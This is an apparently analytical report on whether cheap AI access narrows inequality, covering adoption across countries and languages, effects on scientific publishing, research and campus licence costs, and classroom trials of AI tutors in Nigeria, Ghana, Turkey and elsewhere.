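A free model is less useful to people whose language it handles badly. In work behind the *AI Diffusion Report* (2025), Microsoft researchers compared countries where most people speak a low-resource language, one with little text to train models on, with other countries of similar income and internet access. The share of people using AI was about 20% lower in the low-resource-language countries.

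Better models have removed much of this handicap for some large languages. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, GPT-4o scored 69% in Japanese and 75% in English in 2024. A year later, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. Microsoft links this improvement to the surge in AI use in East Asia. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by a third in Japan and by 43% in South Korea. In the following quarter, South Korea's share rose from 37.1% to 40.6%.

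The timing fits, but Japan also introduced national AI policies in the same period, and OpenAI released a popular image generator shortly before it. Cheaper tokens cannot explain Japan's faster growth, because prices fell everywhere and use in most countries grew much more slowly. Speakers of Yoruba or Lao may wait longer for the same improvement, and the wait depends more on training data than on price. They also pay more per sentence when they pay by the token. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

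#### Skills, employers and trust

Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers what kept them from using ChatGPT. The workers mainly said that their employers restricted it and that they needed training. Hardly any of the answers concerned money, but Denmark is a rich country and ChatGPT has a free plan. In an experiment, the researchers then told some workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their own job tasks. These workers revised their beliefs and said they intended to use it more, but hardly any more of them ended up using it.

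Employers' actions seem to matter much more than what workers hear. In the later Danish survey, 47% of workers had used a chatbot where the employer did not encourage it, compared with 83% where the employer did. Some of that difference may arise because firms with many keen users are more likely to encourage use. Encouragement also often came with an in-house model or a training course, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Many employers have yet to settle on a policy. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports that in a Microsoft survey of people who already use AI at work, only 26% worldwide thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy.

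Lack of trust could help explain low use in rich countries, but it does not explain the gap between rich and poor ones. A survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced ones. The respondents in emerging economies were probably more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Stanford HAI reports that the United States had the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI of the countries surveyed, at 31%. This fits its modest rank in AI use, but a single country is weak evidence.

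The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds management and institutions to the list. It recommends that developing countries adapt cheap models to particular tasks and local languages instead of building frontier models. This is the only one of these remedies that low token prices directly support.

### When someone else pays

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues, reports a six-month experiment that tests the third premise by removing the price. It involved 7,137 office workers in 66 firms. The firms gave a randomly chosen group Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into the email, meeting and writing programs they already had. Of those who received it, 80% used it in the second half of the experiment, and these users spent two hours a week less on email. This high rate of use favours the premise. But the experiment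 removed most of the other barriers along with the price, since the firms had volunteered, the tool appeared inside programs that people had open all day, and the employer plainly approved.

Otis, Delecourt and colleagues offered men and women who owned small businesses in Kenya the same chance to use ChatGPT, and women were still about 13% less likely to take it up. This gap was smaller than in most of their 18 studies, so unequal access may explain some of the difference between men and women, but not all of it.

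The largest giveaway of paid AI plans has been in India. In the second half of 2025, Perplexity, an AI search company, gave a year of its paid plan to customers of the mobile operator Airtel, Google gave 18 months of AI Pro to customers of Airtel's rival Jio, and OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year. Yet India is not on Microsoft's list of the 15 countries where the share of people using AI grew fastest up to March 2026. Russia is last on that list at 24.6%, so India's growth was lower. India already had free plans, so the offers probably gave existing users more access and drew in few new ones. Existing users may also have done more with AI as a result, but Microsoft's measure only covers how many people use it.

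#### Who gains

Evidence is mixed on the fourth premise, that everyone with access benefits equally. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained most and the best hardly gained, which narrowed the productivity gap between them.

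In Kenya, a free AI adviser widened the gap between stronger and weaker small businesses. Otis and colleagues gave the adviser, built on GPT-4 and available through WhatsApp, to some of 640 small-business owners. On average, it made no detectable difference to their business results. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse than similar owners without the adviser.

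The two settings required different amounts of judgment from users. The support assistant had learned from the company's best agents and suggested a reply to a specific customer, so a novice who copied it usually did well. The shopkeepers had to decide what to ask, which suggestion suited their business and how to carry it out. If this is why the results differed, equal access will tend to narrow the gaps in performance between people in well-defined jobs and widen them in open-ended ones. The two studies cannot establish this, because they covered different people using different models.

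Experience with the tool may widen the benefit gap further. In Anthropic's sample of a million Claude conversations from February 2026, those of people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those of newer users. The difference was 3 points when comparing only conversations about the same narrow task, and 4 points after also adjusting for model, country and type of use. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each conversation succeeded, which may favour people whose writing style suits the model.

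The difference could come from practice, or from the kind of person who signs up early and stays, since the data leave out those who gave up. If practice is the cause, someone who starts today can catch up in months, and a country that is three years behind in use will be behind in skill for about as long. If early users were better placed to begin with, the difference will remain however far prices fall.

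## Equality in research

Research is a good place to look for a benefit gap because scientists' output is easy to measure. Databases record who published what, from which country and in which journal.

Researchers buy four main kinds of help from language models. Writing help covers editing, translation and short pieces of code. Literature work means finding, screening and summarising papers. Agents clean data and run analyses. Large-scale inference means giving a model the same small job many thousands of times, such as labelling newspaper articles by topic.

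### The price of a modest project

The table shows the cost of one project at December 2026 list prices. In this project, a researcher uses language models to edit a 7,500-word paper in ten rounds, screen 5,000 abstracts, read 200 papers, run 500 agent tasks of 50 steps each, and label a million texts of about 375 words each.

| Work | Input tokens | Output tokens | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
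| Editing | 0.1 million | 0.2 million | $0.11 | $8.80 |
| Literature | 5.5 million | 1.4 million | $1.25 | $100 |
| Agents | 1,275 million | 25 million | $140 | $1,990 |
| Labelling | 500 million | 100 million | $100 | $8,000 |
| Total | | | $241 | $10,099 |

The Astra price for agents assumes caching and the Luna price does not, so Luna could cost less. A careful researcher would label on Luna and do everything else on Astra, which costs about $2,200.

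An American biomedical researcher with a standard modular grant from the National Institutes of Health can spend up to $250,000 a year on direct costs. Running the whole project on Astra would use 4% of that. The World Academy of Sciences, which funds scientists in developing countries, has offered individuals grants of up to about $15,000. The Astra version would use two-thirds of such a grant, the mixed version 15% and the Luna version under 2%.

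Many researchers have no grant to pay for AI. Springer Nature, a scientific publisher, surveyed 10,480 researchers in 117 countries in March 2026. Only 11% had institutional funding for their main AI tool, and most used free tools or paid for one themselves, according to *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). For them, it is more useful to compare a project's cost with a salary. A full professor at a Nigerian federal university earned roughly 550,000 naira a month in 2025, or about $370. At that salary, the Luna project costs two-thirds of a month's pay, the mixed project six months' pay and the Astra project more than two years' pay.

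Editing is the exception, because even the best model on the list can edit a paper for less than a day's pay. A commercial editor would charge several hundred dollars for a paper of that length.

### Who uses AI to write papers

Most leading journals publish in English, so researchers who learned it as a second language spend more time or money on each paper. In *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release. The more a country's language differed from English, the larger the share of its 2024 articles that contained such words. The share was high in South Korea and Saudi Arabia, lower in Germany and Sweden, and lowest in English-speaking countries.

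The ranking of countries changes when AI-based papers are counted per person. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers all kinds of AI in research since 2002, finds the most such papers per 100,000 people in rich countries, because they have more scientists. There are also gaps within countries. In a 20-country survey, *Is generative AI reshaping academic practices worldwide?* (Mohammadi, Thelwall and Cai, 2026) finds that women were 10% less likely than men to use generative AI for research daily or weekly.

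Filimonovic and colleagues also found that AI-assisted articles from non-English-speaking countries moved closer to the style of American authors. The shift was small, at 0.4% by 2024, and average similarity was already above 0.8. It was largest for teams with no foreign co-authors from countries whose languages are very different from English, which fits with AI replacing a colleague who could correct the English.

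### Whether they publish more

The most prominent study of scientific output is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It covers 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its wording with the human-written originals. They counted authors as adopters from the month of their first abstract that looked AI-assisted, and compared them with similar authors who had no such abstract.

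The output of researchers who adopted language models rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law). Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, with increases ranging from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv. Those with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 24% to 46%. Going by these figures, cheap writing help would shift a noticeable share of the world's papers towards Asia.

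#### A flaw in the dating of adoption

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that dating an author's adoption of AI from their first flagged paper produces an apparent productivity gain even if AI has no effect. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, at random times, and a useless detector flags a fifth of all papers by chance. The month before the first flag contains no flagged papers, so its expected output is 0.8 papers. Afterwards, expected output returns to 1, and the author seems to have become 25% more productive (1 ÷ 0.8).

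They then tried this on real arXiv preprints. With a copy of the original detector, the average gain was 0.36 log points, or 43%. When they flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find", the gain was 0.37. Flagging at random gave 0.30, and running the detector on papers from before ChatGPT gave 0.11.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the flaw was real but argued that it explained only part of the gain. The detector still showed a gain 13% to 20% larger than random flags assigned at the same rate. Authors who adopted AI in 2023 posted 17% to 25% more papers in early 2024 than in early 2022, although other changes in those two years could have contributed. The most conservative comparison gave a gain of 7%. The team does not claim that AI caused any of these gains. The reply makes a positive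 association credible, but its estimates of 7% to 25% are well below the 36% first published for arXiv.

The flaw matters even more for equality, because the false gain grows with the share of papers flagged. Flagging 10% of papers produces a false gain of 11%, and flagging 30% produces one of 43%. Authors who struggle with English use AI more, so a detector will probably flag more of their papers and exaggerate their gain more. The reply recalculates only the overall gain, so the difference between language groups remains uncertain.

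#### Other estimates

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output. We Should Embrace It*, followed economists, sociologists and psychologists from 2021 to 2024 and matched each AI user with similar non-users. Users published 15% more papers in 2023 and 36% more in 2024, with larger gains for early-career researchers and those outside English-speaking countries. But they identified users by words like "delve", and someone who writes more papers has more chances to use such a word, so the estimates may be too high.

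Kwon and Yang (2025), in *Large Language Models in Academia*, studied 4,582 computer scientists at 194 leading American universities and found that publication rates rose about 8% after language models appeared. Junior researchers gained more than senior ones, but native English speakers widened their lead over non-native speakers. Non-native speakers at these universities already work in English every day, so the study is weak evidence about researchers in Seoul or Lagos. It does show that better access to writing help doesn't always help non-native speakers most.

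### Quality and recognition

Writing more papers helps a researcher's career only if journals accept them and other scientists read them. Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of quality. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published, while among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

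Polished English used to be a rough sign that authors had taken care, but editors can infer much less from it now that anyone can produce it with AI for a few cents. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead judge papers by the author's reputation or university, which would hurt the newcomers whom AI had helped to write. A member of the editors' panel in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) feared that rising numbers of submissions could have the same effect, because overwhelmed editors may rely on authors they already know.

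Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, analysed 69,209 papers in health informatics and found no consistent difference in citations between AI-assisted papers and others over equal periods after publication. The AI-assisted papers more often had first authors from non-English-speaking countries, and slightly more often had authors from low- and middle-income countries.

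Poorer countries' gains look narrower across science as a whole. *Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) compares communication and marketing, where a paper depends heavily on its prose, with geometry and condensed matter physics, where it depends less. From 2022 to 2023, the share of first authors from poorer countries grew 3.7 percentage points more in the writing-heavy fields than in the other two. From 2022 to 2024, it grew 2.9 points more. A broader analysis of 154 countries and ten fields found no stable shift in total output or in highly cited papers. The proposed explanation is that AI makes it easier to turn finished research into publishable English but does not provide the data, funding, contacts or reputation that the research needs.

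A researcher's topic can add to the disadvantage. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), a review, points out that AI helps most in subjects with plenty of data. A researcher studying a local crop disease or a minority language may have very little data for a model to use.

### Agents and evaluation on an academic budget

The prices in the first table rise steeply from editing to agents, and a group can always run more agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Hammond, 2025) divides unequal access into whether people can get agents at all, how capable those agents are and how many they can run. Falling prices do little to reduce inequality in the number of agents. At $4 per task on Astra, a company laboratory with $1 million can run 250,000 tasks, and a university group with $1,000 can run 250. If the price falls tenfold, both can run ten times as many, and the ratio is still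 1,000 to one.

That ratio matters more for some kinds of work than for others. A small group with a clear question may need only a few dozen tasks, since running the same regression 1,000 times adds nothing. In a search through thousands of candidate molecules or proofs, each extra attempt is another chance of success.

Researchers who study the models themselves have a harder problem. The cost of running a whole benchmark on the newest models has not fallen, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that this strains small academic groups, especially when a study covers many models. The makers of one long-document test spent $5,000 evaluating GPT-4 alone. Three full runs of the Intelligence Index on Fable 5, enough for a rough estimate of how much the score varies by chance, would cost nearly twice the $15,000 grant.

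Someone who wants to know whether a new model is safe or accurate has to test that model, while other buyers can wait for a cheaper one. Private firms like Artificial Analysis have taken over much of this testing. Gundlach and colleagues value the firms' data but note that the firms don't make some of it, including historical prices and benchmark costs, easily available to the public.

The models academics use have also fallen further behind in size. The review of AI in research cites an estimate that the median model scientists adopted in 2024 was 26 times smaller than the median model developers built that year, compared with 1.8 times in 2019. Part of this gap exists because researchers save money by using small models, which are often the sensible choice for labelling texts. The gap also means that much published work on what language models can do is about models well below the frontier.

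### Models that are not for sale

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a system running a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider (2026) reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

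Mathematicians' published reactions have mostly been about the quality of the work. OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on that problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Aaronson, after whom the other conjecture is partly named, wrote in November that human experts had gone through that conjecture's proof and understood it.

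Anyone can read these proofs, and many come with code that a computer can check, so a mathematician in Kampala can build on them as easily as one at Princeton. But researchers don't have an equal chance to make the discoveries. A company with an unreleased model can suddenly solve a problem that a doctoral student has worked on for three years. Lower prices don't help the student until the company sells the model.

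Outsiders also can't judge how far ahead the unreleased models are, since they can't run them on problems of their own choosing. A company can choose which problems its unreleased models work on. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that in automated research generally, the organisations able to afford the best systems may determine which questions those systems investigate. The problem is less severe in mathematics, where a model needs little besides computing, than in biology, where it may also need an automated laboratory and proprietary data.

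### Programmes that give researchers access

Governments, AI companies and developers of open models have each tried to widen access, and the three approaches reach different people.

#### Public computing

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and companies that donate computing time and access to models. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply with a proposal, and those accepted pay nothing. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot has been much smaller. It had several hundred projects by late 2025, when the NSF was offering up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme.

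NAIRR can narrow the gap between a small American college and a rich university, but it doesn't help a scientist in Nigeria. Some poorer countries have programmes of their own. In 2025, India's government was renting out AI chips to researchers, students and startups at about 65 rupees an hour, so 100 hours cost about $75. Few low-income countries could afford to buy chips on that scale.

#### Free access from AI companies

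In July 2026, OpenAI announced a larger offer, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. It promises free use of OpenAI's frontier models to 100,000 researchers in the sciences, mathematics and engineering, starting with 10,000 that summer and expanding through 2027. Each researcher can invite up to four collaborators from the same institution. OpenAI does not train its models on participants' data by default, according to *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* (Constantin, 2026).

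Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* reports that the programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million. If $250 million went entirely to these researchers, each would receive $2,500 worth of access, slightly more than the cost of the mixed project above. If each researcher shared that with four collaborators, it would come to $500 per person.

Eligibility is the main limit. Researchers have to work at institutions that OpenAI selects. The first included the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris, both among the most prestigious in the world. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, so 100,000 researchers would be about 1% of the total. The offer also leaves out the humanities, where grants tend to be small.

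Labelling a million texts requires the API rather than a chat account. A separate OpenAI programme has given researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic's AI for Science programme, launched in 2025, offered up to $20,000 over six months, mainly in biology. A $1,000 credit would pay for labelling ten million texts with Luna, or about 125,000 with Astra. These programmes suit projects with an end date, but they are an awkward basis for independent evaluation because researchers depend on the goodwill of the company whose model they are testing.

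#### Open-weight models and replication

Closed models make experiments hard for other scientists to repeat because sellers withdraw them. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 72% relied on at least one version that the seller had since marked for retirement, and 34% on one that the seller had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so in many other cases a reader cannot tell which version was used.

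Waiting for lower prices has a disadvantage specific to research. A group that could not afford GPT-4 in 2023 can now use a better model for a few cents, but it may not be able to check a result that someone else obtained with GPT-4.

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, and over half of the papers published since 2023 used at least one. Most of these models were small, with a median of 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Dong and colleagues also measured how unevenly institutions used each type of model, on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (a single user). The score for closed models fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026, and small open models reached a similar level. The older, freely available models that the field used before ChatGPT scored 0.81, so access to closed and small open models is now almost as widespread as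 access to those models was. Open models with more than 70 billion parameters were still at 0.90.

Papers from richer countries are more likely to use open models, even though these models are free to download. In each year since 2023, countries where the share of papers using open models was 10 percentage points higher had 20% to 33% higher income per head. Use of closed models was less strongly linked to income, probably because researchers can use them through an API without needing hardware to run them. In Brazil, only 23% of papers used an open model, the lowest share among the 20 countries and regions with the most papers.

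A researcher who rents an open model by the token needs no graphics card and can move to another host if the first one drops the model. A group in Brazil could run its experiment that way and report the exact version it used, and a group with its own machines could repeat the work years later from a saved copy.

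## Equality in education

A research paper edited with AI is worth as much to science as one edited by a colleague. But the main value of a school essay is what the pupil learns by writing it, and a pupil who hands in a better essay with a chatbot's help may have learned less. The benefit gap in education therefore depends on what students can do later without the chatbot.

### Student offers and campus licences

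AI companies have given students free months of their paid plans. In spring 2025, OpenAI offered college students in the United States and Canada two months of ChatGPT Plus. That August, Google offered a year of AI Pro, worth about $240, to adult students in the United States, Japan, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil who signed up by early October. Both offers were much shorter than a typical degree program. Anthropic has mostly worked through universities, starting in April 2025 with Northeastern University in Boston, the London School of Economics and Champlain College in Vermont.

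OpenAI made a version of ChatGPT free for American schoolteachers until June 2027. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands free ChatGPT for Teachers to 55 school systems* that the programme now reaches school systems in 20 states.

Campus licences last as long as the university keeps paying, and their price per head has dropped quickly. The table shows this price for two Californian university systems, using contract figures from LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*, UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* and Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The University of California (UC) headcount of about 565,000 comes from Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

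| Agreement for ChatGPT Edu | Price | Users covered | Price per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California State University, first half of 2025 | $1.9 million for six months | 40,000 | $95 |
| California State University, July 2025 to June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 | $30 |
| California State University, from July 2026 | $13 million a year | up to 675,000 | $19 |
| UC Davis, staff licences | | | $144 |
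| University of California, from December 2026 | $1.2 million a year | about 565,000 | $2.12 |

California State University has fewer people than its OpenAI contract allows. Local News Matters (2026) reports 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, so the price is $24 a year per person. Only about 47% of them had activated an account by September, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026). If that share holds, the price is about $52 a year per account holder, which is still less than three months of ChatGPT Plus costs.

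The University of California pays about a tenth as much per head as California State University, which teaches a larger share of students from poor families. The two agreements are dated six months apart and may allow different amounts of use, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, a public university's budget and bargaining position seem to matter more here than the price of a token. At list prices, $2.12 buys about 800 answers from GPT-6 Luna.

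A University of California spokesperson defended the deal as giving students the tools "regardless of their ability to afford them". That argument is fair within one university, but the deal does not help students at colleges without a licence or young people who never enrol. Faculty leaders had asked for more say, and Melhado (2026) reports in *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* that they worried about the academic consequences of AI.

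A national scheme can avoid gaps in access between institutions. Estonia's AI Leap, which pays for AI tools and trains the teachers, started in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and 3,000 teachers. That December, El Salvador announced a plan to give a million pupils in more than 5,000 state schools a tutor based on Grok, xAI's model.

### Who uses AI to study

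Nearly all British undergraduates already use AI. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time students in December 2025 on behalf of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Some 95% used AI in some way, and 94% had used it for assessed work. Differences by family background appear only for particular uses. Of students whose household's main earner had a professional, managerial or clerical job, 59% used AI to generate text, against 51% of those from manual or unemployed households. About a fifth of the first group used it to write code, and a similar share to analyse data, against 13% of the second group for each.

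Stephenson and Armstrong don't know what causes these differences, and they point out that ChatGPT has a free version. Their figures suggest that price is a small part of the cause. When students were asked what made them less likely to use AI, 17% chose the cost of the tools, down from 20% a year before, while 42% chose the risk that their university would accuse them of cheating.

Among American teenagers, by contrast, poorer pupils rely on AI more. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* covers 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, surveyed in autumn 2025. One in five teenagers from households earning under $30,000 a year did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, as did a similar share from households earning $30,000 to $75,000, compared with 7% from households earning more. About six in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers had used chatbots for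 schoolwork, compared with roughly half of white teenagers.

Poorer American teenagers have more than caught up with richer ones in using chatbots, but this doesn't show that their education has become more equal. A pupil who does most of their homework with a chatbot might be getting the patient explanations that a richer classmate gets from a parent, or might be copying answers. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two, though the difference greatly affects what the pupil learns.

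The largest source is PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies in 2025. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports from this data that, on average across OECD countries, 14% of students never or almost never used a chatbot for any of four kinds of schoolwork. These non-users tended to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones, the reverse of the American finding. Both findings can be right because Pew measured how much of their schoolwork teenagers did with AI, while the OECD measured how often they used it and included many countries where families have fewer devices than in the United States.

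Pupils who don't use AI for specific tasks score higher. Peoples Gazette (2026) reports that those who never or almost never used it to draft or research their written work scored 509 in science, against 481 for daily users. The 28-point difference equals about a year and a half of schooling. The OECD adjusts such comparisons for family background, so differences in family wealth shouldn't explain the gap. But the test can't show that AI lowered the scores, because struggling pupils may be more likely to use it. Pupils who used AI weekly "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users, while those who used it for this purpose rarely or daily did worse.

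Use is also growing so fast that surveys soon become outdated. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that the share of American students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% during 2025.

### Having the tool and being taught to use it

A licence gives every student the same tool, but the teaching that goes with it varies. Across the OECD, about six in ten pupils said a teacher had asked them in class to judge the quality of something AI had generated, with national figures ranging from 31% to over 80%. Pupils from poorer families were less likely to have done this. The OECD warns of a new social divide between those who learn to question AI and those who only have access to it.

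Pupils who had lessons in judging AI output and used AI to learn at least once a week scored slightly higher than everyone else. The lessons may not be the cause, since better schools may be more likely to offer them. After adjusting for the background of pupils and schools, the OECD found no link on average between these lessons and science scores.

Only about one in three American middle and high school students reported a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework, according to K-12 Dive, and fewer than one in ten said that their school allowed it. Two national surveys described by Education Week (2026) found that teenagers want more guidance than they get. RAND found that by autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty American school districts had trained teachers to use AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts.

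Students arrive at university with unequal experience of AI. A third of British undergraduates had not used generative AI at school, and men were 12 percentage points more likely than women to have used it. Universities now provide AI tools to 38% of students, up from 9% two years earlier. Teaching has lagged behind, as 68% of students thought AI skills essential but only 48% felt that their lecturers were helping them develop these skills for a career. Students in the Russell Group, which includes Britain's most prestigious research universities, were more likely to feel encouraged to use AI (39%) than those at other universities founded before 1992 (30%).

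### What the experiments found

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between the pupils who use it and those who don't, which surveys can't do. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb note in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* that schools are adopting AI faster than researchers can evaluate it, and there are still few good experiments. Researchers usually express learning gains in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would lift a pupil in the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile.

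#### Supervised sessions in Nigeria and Ghana

The most encouraging result for poor countries comes from Benin City, Nigeria. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), Martín De Simone, Federico Tiberti and colleagues at the World Bank evaluated an after-school programme for first-year senior secondary pupils. The researchers chose at random who could attend. Pupils worked on English with Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, twice a week for six weeks, while teachers guided the sessions.

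The programme raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31. Pupils at all levels benefited, but girls and pupils who already had good grades gained most. Because girls had started behind boys, the programme narrowed the gap between them, but it widened the gap between pupils with good grades and the rest.

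The researchers equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The figure is that large mainly because pupils there learn so little in an ordinary year. The researchers compared the programme with no programme, and pupils who attended got up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room, so some of the gain would probably have appeared without any AI.

A trial in Ghana used a simpler tool for longer. Rising Academies, a company that runs schools in West Africa, built Rori, a mathematics tutor that works through WhatsApp on a basic phone. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Owen Henkel and colleagues, 2024) covers about 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools. At some of the schools, pupils used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, on top of their normal lessons. Their mathematics scores grew by 0.37 standard deviations more than those of pupils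 at the other schools.

This is a large effect, but the trial assigned only 11 schools, each as a whole, to use Rori or not. An unusually good head teacher or a long absence of teachers at one school could account for a fair part of the difference. The result is also an average over pupils, so it doesn't show whether the weakest gained most.

#### The crutch effect in Turkey

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions and took an exam without help after each one.

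One group practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used a tutor version, which came with the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem and instructions to give hints but not the answer. A control group used textbooks and notes.

| Group | Score in practice, compared with control | Score in the exam, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
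| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the plain chatbot often just asked for the answer. They did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less, so they had no reason to change their habits. The tutor version's safeguards removed the harm but did not produce a gain, even though its users had solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group.

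The trial covered a single school, so it can't show how pupils in poorer schools would fare. It is relevant to inequality when combined with Pew's survey. If poorer American teenagers use ordinary chatbots for most of their schoolwork, and use them as the Turkish pupils did, free access is reducing what they learn from homework. Nobody has tested this directly.

The OECD takes the Turkish finding seriously in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* reports that studies in Canada, France, Sweden and the Netherlands had comparable results. According to Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results*, tools built for teaching do better than general chatbots. This matters for equality because the chatbots anyone can use without limit are mostly general ones, while schools have to find, pay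 for and supervise teaching tools. Pupils can ask a general chatbot for hints only, but this depends on their motivation.

#### Helping the tutor instead of the pupil

Pupils can't copy answers from Tutor CoPilot because only their tutor sees it. It reads an online tutoring chat and suggests what the human tutor could write next, such as a hint or a question that gets the pupil to explain the mistake. Rose Wang, Ana Ribeiro and colleagues at Stanford (2024) tested it with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from disadvantaged American communities. Pupils whose tutors had the program passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others.

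For pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was 9 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence that AI can help most where teaching is weakest, which matters for poor schools because they often have to rely on inexperienced staff. Similarly, in the customer-support study, suggested replies helped novices far more than experts. However, the test covered each lesson's own topic, and a pupil can pass it and still forget the material by the summer.

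More recent trials also support pairing the model with a human. Late in 2025, Google and the British education company Eedi published a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, drafted messages to pupils, and a human tutor checked them, approving about three-quarters with little or no change. These pupils got 66% of new problems right on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had only a human tutor. The trial was small, and the difference could be due to chance.

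Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment that compared four ways for medical students to practise diagnosis on virtual patients. Students with both AI and feedback from lecturers did best. Those with AI alone did worst, below students who had only the cases, and were the most confident. Rakesh Patel, one of the researchers, compared giving students AI alone to handing a sports car to someone who can't drive yet.

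### What it costs to tutor a pupil

Tokens are now a tiny part of the cost of tutoring. Suppose a pupil has two half-hour sessions a week for 36 weeks. In each session, the pupil sends 20 messages of 50 tokens, and the model uses 1,000 tokens per reply, of which the pupil sees 250. Every call resends the conversation so far and 1,000 tokens of teaching instructions. Each session therefore uses 78,000 input and 20,000 output tokens, which cost 1.8 cents on GPT-6 Luna and $1.42 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The year's tokens cost $1.28 on Luna and about $103 on Astra.

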